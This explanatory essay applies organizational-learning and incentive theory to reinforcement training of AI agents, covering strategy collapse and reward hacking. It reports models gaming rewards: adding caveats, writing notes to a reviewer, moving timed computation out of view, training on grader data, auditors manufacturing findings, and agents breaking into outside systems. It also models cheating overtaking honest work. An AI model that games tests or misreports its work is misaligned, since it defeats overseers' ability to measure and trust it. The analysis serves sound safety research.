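Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that learners form biased estimates of an option even if they only try it less often after a disappointing result, rather than abandon it. Suppose a learner tries the risky option once, then nine more times if the first payoff was positive but only once more if it was negative. The average estimate across learners is then 0.36, still below the true 0.5, because a lucky first payoff is averaged with nine others and an unlucky one with only one. Denrell also found that most learners underestimate the option even if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

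This version is closer to agent training, where an update makes a behaviour rarer but seldom removes it. The rarer the behaviour gets, the longer a mistake about it can last, because fewer attempts include it. Common behaviours appear many times in each batch, so bad luck mostly averages out. The hot stove effect should therefore matter most for behaviours that were rare to begin with.

Whether an early bias fades also depends on how good outcomes are overall. In three experiments reported in *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* (Harris, Fiedler and colleagues, 2020), people saw early evidence that made one option look better, then chose freely. Their preference lasted when most outcomes were positive but not when most were negative. People have little reason to try the alternative when results are good, but bad results drive them to it. This may be another reason banks stay committed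 to the routines they happened to have in a boom.

### Competency traps

Practice gives a familiar method a further advantage. Suppose the example bank's usual way of merging computer systems saves \$10 million per deal. A new way would save only \$7 million on the first deal, then \$1 million more on each later deal until it reached \$12 million. The new way's total savings would first exceed the old way's at the eighth deal, and the bank would see that deal's result in the eleventh year. A bank that stays with the old way is in a competency trap, which means it keeps using an inferior method because practice has made that method pay better than a superior one it hasn't tried.

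In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) argue that the trap gets harder to escape as a firm gets better at something, because the firm does more of it and would lose more by spending time on anything else. Their example is Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T and then had to close its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. Programmes that standardize a firm's processes can have a similar effect.

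The opposite can also happen. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to perform poorly until people have practice with them. A firm that drops each new idea after one disappointment can go from one to the next without getting good at any. Levinthal and March call this the failure trap.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, describes the general problem. A firm needs both exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the use and refinement of what it already knows. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so a firm that learns from its results will tend to explore too little.

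He illustrated this with a simulated organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The organization also has an official set of beliefs, which he calls its code. In each period, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. Nobody observes the facts directly, so all improvement comes from differences between people. Eventually everyone agrees, whether or not they are right, and learning stops.

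In March's model, the organization's beliefs ended up most accurate when the code was updated quickly from the beliefs of people who were slow to adopt it. Where people adopted it quickly, moderate staff turnover helped, because new recruits sometimes knew something that was missing from the code, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered even more when each fact had a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance. With 10 percent turnover per period, it stayed moderately accurate.

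The copies of an agent in training share every update, so they resemble the fastest possible adopters. Their attempts differ only because of randomness in the model's choice of words and variation in the environment.

### Failures that go missing

Levinthal and March argue that learning leads organizations to overlook the long run, other parts of the organization or the economy, and failures. Ford overlooked the long run when it perfected a car it would have to replace. A firm overlooks the rest of the economy when it lets others explore first, which it has reason to do because an explorer bears the whole cost and its rivals can copy whatever works.

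The managers who make the big decisions have seen fewer failures than they should expect in future, partly because firms promote people with good records and some of those people were lucky. Rare events cause a similar problem. Engineers who work on nuclear safety almost never see a disaster, so they tend to overestimate how safe their plants are. Scientists underestimate their chances of making a major discovery because they almost never make one.

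Studying other firms may not fill the gap, because the firms that failed worst may no longer exist. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) examines this problem. Suppose 1,000 firms follow a safe practice that always returns 5 percent. Another 1,000 follow a risky practice that returns 25 percent for half of them and loses 25 percent for the other half, and the 500 that lose money go out of business. Anyone who studies only the survivors will find that the risky practice returns 20 points more than the safe one, but across all the firms that tried it, it returns 5 points less.

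Outcome-based training has an advantage here because it updates the model on failed attempts as well as successful ones. But developers sometimes train a model only on successful attempts, and then the failures are missing again. If a command rescued half of the attempts that used it and ruined the other half, the training data would include only the attempts it rescued.

### How a head start grows

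Training is supposed to make an agent's behaviour less varied, since it replaces bad actions with good ones. It can also drop one good approach in favour of another that is no better. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved this for a simple model in which an agent chooses among several fixed approaches. Approach $i$ has a share $w_i$ of attempts and an average reward $r_i$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward over all attempts. Each approach has a score $\eta_i$ that sets its share, $w_i \propto e^{\eta_i}$, and training changes the score at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar R)$. If two approaches earn the same top reward $r^*$, subtracting one rate from the other gives

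$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R).$$

This is positive whenever approach $i$ is the more common of the two and some attempts still use a worse one. The two have equal advantages, but the agent tries the more common one more often, so it gets more reinforcement. Suppose two approaches always succeed, a third always fails, and the agent starts out using them in 20, 10 and 70 percent of its attempts. As training raises its success rate, the first pulls away from the second:

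| Success rate | First approach | Second approach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 92% | 7% | 14 to 1 |

An approach can get a head start by chance. The research group Geodesic simulated a similar model in which two equally good approaches began with equal shares. In some runs the agent ended up favouring one approach and in others the second, depending on which it happened to try first. The outcomes varied more when each update was large and used few attempts.

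In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest approach succeeded on 80 percent of tasks and a cheat always earned the reward. If the agent tried the cheat rarely enough at the start, it learned the honest approach first but switched to the cheat with enough further training. A head start for one behaviour can therefore delay a more highly rewarded one without preventing it. Geodesic stress that toy models like this don't prove that language models behave the same way.

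Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that behaves like this. They trained a model with a billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels.

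The model could still answer, but training had selected the character that didn't use this ability. The researchers set up the two characters deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. A goal an agent picked up early might persist similarly if it earned as much reward as the intended goal.

### Collapse in agents trained on games

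*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that variety disappeared in small agents trained on simple games and on WebShop. In two of the games, a choice between two gambles and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, scores rose at first and then collapsed. The agents at first reasoned about the gambles in varied ways but later repeated the same phrases, a pattern the researchers call an echo trap. On WebShop, where the model was good from the start, scores kept improving.

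The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task sometimes fell well before the average reward collapsed. In one run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread fell sharply around update 40 and the average reward collapsed around update 90. On Sokoban, both fell together around update 10. A drop in the spread doesn't always signal a coming collapse, because the spread also shrinks when an agent gets consistently good at a task.

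The agents' written reasoning also shrank, from about 307 to 90 tokens per response on Sokoban over 200 updates. This may have done little harm, since an agent trained without written reasoning scored almost as well on the same puzzle (20.7 percent, compared with 21.5). *Escaping the Echo Trap*, by Du, Xue and colleagues, describes a similar narrowing in models that reflect on their own answers. Once training had reinforced copying an earlier reflection, the models stopped trying new strategies.

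Variety can also be superficial. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the variety in an agent's reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The total entropy $H(Z)$ measures how unpredictable the reasoning is. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation $X$, and $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much it varies when the situation stays the same. An agent that picks one of eight fixed plans at random, whatever the task, has three bits of entropy and no mutual information. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse. Developers who monitor only the variety within each task would think the agent was healthy.

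To detect it, the researchers checked how well they could match a piece of reasoning to the task that produced it. Across training runs, their best measure of this match had a correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. That leaves most of the variation in success unexplained, but the match often fell before performance did.

### One strategy left

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied a similar collapse in models trained on maths, science and programming questions. They define a strategy as a group of attempts that a training update tends to reinforce or suppress together. These groups largely matched different ways of solving a problem, such as algebra and geometry.

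It has been proved that, under typical training settings, group-relative methods will very probably concentrate almost all attempts at a question on one strategy. A model also provably needs a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set to reach a given accuracy. Training can therefore raise accuracy temporarily while using up the variety of strategies that accuracy depends on.

The second proof assumes that different questions mostly have different answers. That assumption fails on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and the researchers note that concentration need not lead to collapse there. Losing variety is also harmless if the surviving strategy works on everything the agent will encounter.

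Variety matters most when only the best of many results counts. March showed that as the number of competitors grows, a firm's chance of finishing first depends less on its average performance and more on how much its performance varies. For example, a firm with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 is about seven times as likely to score above 3 as one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variation matters in the same way when a developer runs an agent many times and keeps the best attempt.

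Huang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a maths competition. Their own method, Mesh Learning, preserves several strategies during training. The model solved 56.7 percent of the problems after Mesh Learning and 43.3 percent after the best standard training, a difference of four problems. When the model had 128 tries at each problem, the lead grew to 32.6 percentage points. Standard training seems to have left the model unable to find some solutions, rather than just less likely to find them.

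### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy for this narrowing is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less predictable. The bonus encourages randomness whether or not it is relevant to the task. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, there is little else to guide the update, so the bonus can push the agent towards generic plans. In *RAGEN-2*'s experiments, changing the bonus mostly changed entropy and hardly improved the match between reasoning and task, and performance collapsed when the bonus was too large.

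Randomness is especially harmful on long tasks. If each of an agent's 300 actions has a 0.1 percent chance of being a destructive command, about 26 percent of attempts will contain at least one. Varying the overall plan and carrying out each plan carefully would be safer.

Another remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. For a common penalty of this kind, the best mix of strategies is

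$$w_i \propto w_i^{\text{start}}\, e^{r_i/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two strategies start out equally common and succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, the better one ends up in more than 99.9 percent of attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up in 73 percent, and with $\beta = 1$ in 52 percent, which keeps the variety but learns almost nothing. Huang and colleagues proved that no fixed penalty of this type can prevent concentration if the difference in reward is large enough.

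Developers can also train only on tasks whose attempts earned varied rewards. On Frozen Lake, *RAGEN* found that keeping the most varied 75 percent delayed collapse from about update 100 to update 140, and keeping 50 percent prevented it during the run. In *RAGEN-2*, a similar filter raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best score on Sokoban from 12.9 to 28.9 percent. But the filter also keeps tasks whose rewards varied because of luck. As the ice on Frozen Lake was made more slippery, the filter's advantage held until about half of the moves were random and disappeared at 80 percent. A firm that studied only its most variable projects would have the same problem in a very noisy market.

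Varied starting points help too, as long as the agent can still compare attempts. *RAGEN* kept the total number of attempts fixed and changed how many went to each task. The table shows how often agents trained on Sokoban succeeded on a version of it with new symbols and on Frozen Lake.

| Attempts per task | Sokoban with new symbols | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 25.4% | 21.5% |
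| 1 | 22.3% | 12.5% |

With 32 attempts per task, the agent sees few tasks, and with one it can't compare different attempts at the same task.

The starting version of a model also affects what it tries in later training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a large model, recommends starting from a version that is more reliable on a single try but not so narrow that later training cannot reach good behaviours. The developers checked this by measuring the best reward over different numbers of tries, and their chosen version did better than its predecessor at every number they tested.

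A more direct remedy is to make the learner retry what it has stopped doing. Mesh Learning does something like this. Another model suggests four methods for each question, the model in training attempts the question with each, and a penalty stops any method from growing much faster than the others. The suggestions alone did little. With ordinary group-relative training, the score on AIME 2026 was 43.3 percent with or without them, and some other training methods did worse with them. The model evidently needed training that kept it using the alternatives, as well as exposure to them.

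Whether a dropped option is worth retrying depends on how many choices are still to come. Suppose half of all risky options have a mean payoff of 0.5, half have a mean of −0.5, and the safe option pays 0. An option that a learner dropped after one negative payoff still has a 31 percent chance of being good. Sixteen more tries would nearly settle whether it is, but would lose about 3 in total on average, because most dropped options are bad. Finding a good one adds 0.5 to every later choice, so at a 31 percent chance the average gain is about 0.15 per choice, and it takes about 20 further choices to make up the loss. At one choice a year, the example bank would need 36 years to break even, counting the 16 tries and the 20 choices after them.

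Avoiding an action after one bad result is sometimes correct. Suppose a command saves an agent a minute in 99 uses out of 100, but in the other use destroys a database that takes 40 hours to rebuild. The agent then loses 23 minutes per use on average, so if it sees the damage once and never uses the command again, it has learned the right lesson. If a training rule made it retry the command ten times, there would be a 90 percent chance that nothing went wrong, and the agent could conclude that the command was safe.

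Developers can let copies of an agent destroy a simulated database as many times as needed to measure the risk, then block the destructive command on real systems. A bank that nearly failed because of one type of loan can't run such a test, so it may be wise to refuse those loans even if the near-failure was bad luck.

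## When the measured result departs from the intended goal

More attempts, more precise credit assignment and wider search make a learner better at earning its reward, but they serve the intended goal only as far as the reward measures it. Firms have long had this problem with pay, because they usually can't pay people for everything they want and have to pay for something they can count.

### Paying for one task among several

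Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which the critics can be right.

In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks. A bonus for one task leads the worker to shift attention to it from tasks that carry no bonus. The harder it is to measure performance on those other tasks, the weaker the bonus should be. A fixed wage can be best even when the firm can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses, because workers on a fixed wage will still do some work on every task.

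Agent training has no direct equivalent of a fixed wage, because an agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns the same reward. The closest option is to leave the task out of training and rely on what the model already does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe two ways to protect unmeasured work without changing the bonus. A firm can restrict what employees do besides their jobs, and it should restrict them most when their work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom to run personal errands during office hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. A firm can also divide work into separate jobs according to how easily it can be measured. The example bank could pay one team for moving an acquired bank's accounts quickly and put another team, on fixed salaries, in charge of keeping the customers.

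Developers also use restrictions, such as cutting an agent off from the internet. Splitting jobs is harder for them because a single model usually learns from many tasks at once, and behavior learned on one task can carry over to another.

### The angle between a measure and a goal

The economist George Baker used a simple model to work out how much value a firm loses when it rewards a faulty measure. Gibbons (2001) derives the model's main results in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. Suppose the bank's integration team can put effort $a_1$ into cutting costs and effort $a_2$ into keeping customers. The true value of its work is $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, its measured performance is $g \cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$, and its cost of effort is $|a|^2/2$. The bank pays a bonus of $b$ for each unit of measured performance.

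One more unit of effort on task $i$ earns the team $b g_i$ and costs it $a_i$, so it chooses $a = bg$. The surplus, which is true value minus the cost of effort, is then

$$S(b) = b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2.$$

This is largest at $b^* = (f \cdot g)/|g|^2$, where it equals

$$S(b^*) = \frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{2|g|^2} = \frac{|f|^2\cos^2\theta}{2},$$

and $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. If the bank could pay for true value directly, the surplus would be $|f|^2/2$. The share it can still reach is therefore $\cos^2\theta$, a ratio that Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, proposes as an index of how well a measure fits a goal.

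Suppose both tasks matter equally but the bank measures only cost cutting, so $f = (1,1)$ and $g = (1,0)$. Ideally, the team puts one unit of effort into each task, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. With the best bonus, $b^* = 1$, the team puts one unit into cutting costs and none into keeping customers, for a value of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.5. The angle between $f$ and $g$ is 45 degrees, so $\cos^2\theta$ is one half, and no other bonus raises the surplus above half the ideal.

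Now suppose money spent on keeping customers counts against the team, so $g = (1,-0.5)$. The team chooses $a = (b, -0.5b)$. The negative second entry means the team drives customers away. At $b = 1$, the true value is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the effort costs $(1^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 0.625$, and the surplus is $-0.125$.

| Bonus rate | Measured performance | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
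| 0.4 (best) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

The measure improves with each row of the table, while the surplus shrinks and then becomes a loss. True value stays positive here, but the cost of effort eventually exceeds it. If keeping customers counted against the team four times as heavily, with $g = (1,-2)$, any bonus would make the true value negative. The break-even points don't carry over to language-model agents, which bear no personal cost of effort, but an agent's reward can still point in a partly wrong direction.

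The $\cos^2\theta$ formula also assumes that the tasks are equally hard and that work on one doesn't affect how hard another is. In Budde's example, a firm values only one task but its measure counts two equally, so the formula gives a share of one half. If work on either task makes the other easier, the correct share is three quarters. In general, the relevant angle is between what people do under the measure and what the firm would ideally have them do.

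A measure can correlate with the goal and still be a poor basis for rewards. Gibbons illustrates this objection of Baker's with accounting earnings and a firm's share price, which both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so paying a manager based on them encourages neglect of the long run, however high the correlation.

### When organizations reward a measure

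Gibbons describes several such cases. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid in advance for services to make earnings grow steadily. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need. But incentive pay can work well when a job is narrow and easy to monitor. A firm that fitted car windscreens raised its output by paying workers for each windscreen they fitted.

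*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) measured the damage at a large vendor of business software. The vendor's commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales, from 2 percent at \$100,000 to 5 percent at \$500,000, 8 percent at \$1 million and 25 percent at \$8 million, according to the economics blog Managerial Econ (2013). If each rate applied to a whole quarter's sales, two \$500,000 deals would earn \$50,000 in commission if closed in separate quarters and \$80,000 if closed in the same quarter.

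Salespeople therefore gave customers larger discounts to close deals in the quarter that suited their commission. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. He also tested whether the vendor was simply charging different customers different prices, but this didn't explain the pattern. The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) describes the data as covering 412 salespeople over seven years, with about 1,100 deals a year averaging \$350,000. On those figures, the loss over the seven years comes to roughly \$160 million to \$215 million.

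Job-training centres can game the timing of their reports. Suppose a centre earns an award if 60 percent of its trainees find work, but only 66 of its 120 trainees, or 55 percent, have done so. If it delays reporting ten of the trainees without jobs, its rate rises to 66 out of 110, or 60 percent, though nobody else has found work. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied this practice in a large government programme. They examined whether it affected only the accounts or also took staff time away from useful work, and found that it harmed the programme's true goal.

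Similarly, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 company executives, and 78 percent said they sacrificed long-term value to keep earnings smooth. To reach an earnings target, managers would rather take actions that could hurt the business later than make accounting choices that the rules allowed. This makes the gaming more expensive for the company, since an accounting choice changes only the reported number.

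The survey is better evidence of how common this is than of how much value it destroys. An earlier version, by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), reports that the same 78 percent of executives would give up value, which is a weaker finding than if they admitted doing so. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) nevertheless conclude in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies destroy more value by striving for earnings targets than investors lost in then-recent high-profile frauds.

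Gaming is hard to study because people hide it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose testing for it indirectly by comparing how well a measure correlates with the true goal before and after an organization starts rewarding performance on that measure. If people are gaming the measure, the correlation should fall, and data from a public-sector organization fitted that prediction.

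Developers could run the same test if experts checked a sample of an agent's work. Suppose that before training, 40 of 100 attempts pass the tests, and experts find that 38 of those 40 are correct, along with 2 of the 60 that fail. After training, 80 pass, and 48 of those are correct, along with 2 of the 20 that fail. The agent's true success rate has risen only from 40 to 50 percent, while its pass rate has doubled, and the correlation between passing and being correct has dropped from 0.92 to 0.40.

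A smaller drop in correlation might occur without anyone gaming the tests. If tests misjudge 5 percent of correct work and 5 percent of incorrect work, their results have a correlation of 0.90 with actual correctness when half the work is correct, but only 0.67 when 95 percent is correct.

### Early indicators

Delay is one reason organizations use faulty measures. The example bank waits three years for the result of an acquisition, but after one year it can know how much it has cut costs and how many customers have left. If it rewards its teams for those numbers, they get feedback before the bank has repeated the same routine several times. Likewise, a developer who wants software that is easy to maintain next year can reward an agent today only for something like passing tests. In both cases the feedback comes sooner, but the measure only partly matches the goal.

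Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement providers as their contracts moved from partly to fully performance-based pay. The change seems to have increased placements among people who were easier to employ, but not how long their jobs lasted. Providers also picked clients who would be easy to place, but this had little effect on the programmes' outcomes, so gaming doesn't always do much harm.

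An early indicator can still be useful if nobody's pay depends on it. A bank that tracks complaints from an acquired bank's customers gets a warning of trouble. If it pays branch staff a bonus for fewer complaints, they have a reason to discourage customers from complaining.

### Several goals and the meaning of success

A firm with several goals also has to decide what counts as a success, a problem that *The Plural of Goal* (Levinthal and Rerup, 2021) examines. If the bank judges acquisitions by market share, cost savings and staff retention, and each measure independently has an even chance of looking good, at least one will look good in 87.5 percent of deals. Managers who choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore call all of those deals successes.

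An agent can't do this because it doesn't choose the rule its grader applies, but the people who train it can if they judge a training run by whichever benchmark happened to improve.

Organizations that measure every goal and insist on improving all of them can get stuck, because few changes improve everything. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009), Ethiraj and Levinthal found that simulated organizations with many loosely related goals tended to get stuck in this way. If a change has an even chance of helping each of five unrelated goals, only one change in 32 helps all five. The simulated organizations did better when they pursued only some of the goals, or pursued different goals in different units or periods. An incomplete measure may therefore be better, despite its distortions, if a complete one would leave people unable to act.

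Agent training usually avoids such a standstill by summing several scores, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. But each additional score also gives the agent another measure to game.

### Reward hacking by language models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a reward meant to encourage honesty, but a model in training kept earning it by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as one of the signs of reward hacking that led the company to discard three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026.

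The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. This kind of spread is why a developer can't easily split jobs between differently rewarded copies of one model. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model had learned these behaviours, changed the training environments and continued from there. A firm can't do the same with salespeople who have learned to game their commissions, because changing the commissions doesn't make them forget what they learned.

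Both the problem and the difficulty of spotting it had appeared before. Anthropic didn't detect until late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released in early 2025, tended to hack rewards. Mythos Preview later hacked tests of its research ability. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of such cases, describes two methods that no earlier model had used. When asked to make a training program faster, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer recorded only a quick lookup. In a task to build a forecasting model, it found the data that the grader would use for testing and trained on them.

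Group-relative training can quickly reinforce the use of a loophole when the honest route is hard, because the only attempt in a group to pass gets a large advantage even if the agent cheated. Unlike a salesperson, who has to understand a commission plan to exploit it, an agent can stumble on a loophole once, and training can then make the agent more likely to use it again.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. That figure covers broken tasks and wrong settings as well as hackable rewards, so it doesn't show how many environments a model could have cheated in. It also doesn't show how much training the flagged environments supplied.

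Anthropic says that environments where a model can cheat, and those it cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments with hackable rewards, and the model then misbehaved well beyond those tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also named its training environments as a source of the problem after agents from both companies broke into outside systems.

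### Training a model to audit other models

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards for training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden problem behaviour. Such an auditor is hard to reward because someone has to judge whether its findings are true and whether it found them by sound methods.

They began with two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately. One scored the behaviour the auditor brought out in ordinary models by how concerning it was. The other was a pass or fail for finding a behaviour planted in a model's instructions. The auditors learned to hack both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they hadn't established. Under the first reward, the auditor came to press models to confess, and under the second it became aggressive and manipulative.

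Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This reward was harder to hack. One likely reason is that a judge who sees one investigation alone may take an alarming tone as a sign of a serious discovery, while a judge who sees two can notice that only one gives evidence for its conclusion. Group-relative training alone doesn't provide this protection, because the grader still scores each attempt separately and an exaggerated report can come out above the group's average.

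The tasks also had to change for the comparison to work. If every model in training has a planted behaviour, an auditor that always reports a problem is never wrong. Rosu and Wang had to mix in harmless models to keep false alarms rare, and in their best version these made up half of each batch. In the terms of Baker's model, false accusations had no effect on the measure until harmless models were added.

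| Score | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor matched Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on the overall score, and it scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms. Realism rose from 4.6 although the reward didn't target it separately, so training can also have useful side effects. The auditor's skill carried over to models whose hidden behaviour came from training rather than instructions. In this experiment, the comparison was more robust than two particular scores, but that doesn't show comparisons are safe in general, since an auditor trained for longer might learn what persuades the judge.

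### Repairing the measure or weakening the incentive

An organization with a faulty measure can limit the damage by tying a smaller bonus to it, but to gain more than the best bonus allows, it has to improve the measure. In the bank example with $g = (1,-0.5)$, the best bonus captures only a tenth of the possible surplus. If the bank stops counting the cost of keeping customers against the team, so that $g = (1,0)$, it can capture half.

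Strengthening an incentive can backfire. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance. Dealerships paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their target. The advance payments seem to have hurt performance, partly by strengthening the incentive to game the target, although the estimates are imprecise. Behavioural economists had expected the opposite, because they thought people would work harder to avoid a loss.

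When training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, developers can't weaken an incentive by making rewards smaller, because halving every reward leaves every advantage unchanged. They can instead train for fewer updates or strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was one of the remedies for narrowed search.

Suppose an agent works carefully in 50 percent of its attempts at a task, carelessly in 49 percent and cheats in 1 percent. Careful work succeeds 80 percent of the time and careless work 40 percent. Cheating always passes the tests and never solves the task. The formula given earlier for the penalty leads to these results at different strengths $\beta$:

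| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of cheating | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 82% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 90% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 0.2% |

Moderate training helps because careful work replaces careless work before cheating takes over. With further training, the pass rate keeps rising while real success collapses. A developer who sees only the test results cannot tell when to stop, so even weakening the incentive by the right amount requires a separate check of the work.

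Repairing the grader so that it catches enough cheats and gives them zero makes careful work earn more on average than cheating. On this task, the grader has to catch more than 20 percent of cheats. The example software agent with 300 actions succeeds honestly only about 5 percent of the time, so the grader would have to catch more than 95 percent of cheats on its task. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, every cheat the grader misses earns more than any honest attempt. It may therefore be better to leave out very hard tasks until the agent can sometimes solve them honestly than to keep patching the grader.

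Penalizing cheating reduces the share of cheats the grader must catch. If a caught cheat earns −1 instead of zero, the grader on the 300-action task needs to catch only about 48 percent. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to cheat in ways the grader doesn't recognize. Anthropic worried about this when it installed software to detect attempts to break out of training environments, so it modified the software to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

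Another option is to start with someone who already cares about what the measure leaves out. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows in a model that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean towards the poorly measured part of the job. The firm can then pay strongly for the rest without the manager neglecting that part. Something similar may work for AI agents, as Anthropic reports that environments designed to teach good values can substantially reduce reward hacking. In the example above, if the agent had started out cheating in 0.01 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent, the share of cheating at $\beta = 0.05$ would have been about 1 percent instead of 52 percent, although a weak enough penalty would still have led to cheating in most attempts.

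Repair also depends on people acting on what the checks find. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models and said better training environments were the likely reason. It also acknowledged there that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

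## What goal an agent learns from its rewards

Suppose the example bank pays two branch managers according to how many of an acquired bank's customers still have an account after a year. One manager wants to serve the customers well, and the other wants a high number. In most situations they act the same way and earn the same bonus, but when a customer asks to close an account that is costing her money, only the first manager will help her close it. Developers have a similar problem with agents, because an agent can earn full reward by pursuing the intended goal, by pursuing something that was merely correlated with it in training, or by trying to please the grader.

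### When managers mistake the measure for the strategy

Much of the gaming in the previous section was deliberate. A Heinz manager who moved a shipment date presumably knew that this made the company no richer. In surrogation, by contrast, managers treat a performance measure as if it were the strategy it stands for, often without noticing. If the bank's strategy is to keep customers satisfied and it measures this with a survey score, a manager who surrogates will take a rising score to mean that customers are happier, even if the branch has merely stopped surveying people who complained.

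In experiments reported in *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that people surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of a strategy than when it depended on only one. A plausible reason is that people can easily substitute a single number for a vague idea like satisfaction, but several numbers sometimes conflict. A manager whose survey score and customer complaints both go up has to think about what satisfaction means.

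In Baker's model, a second measure helps by changing which efforts earn a bonus. Here it also changes what the manager thinks the goal is, and that belief could matter long after the bonus ends.

Managers have usually at least heard their firm's strategy. A language model also gets a good deal of information about what people want from its training text and each task's instructions. But a policy update uses only the rewards, so it can't favour the intended goal over another goal that earns the same reward in every attempt.

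### The coin at the end of the level

In a well-known example from 2022, an agent playing a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when researchers put the coin somewhere else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this example alongside a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray.

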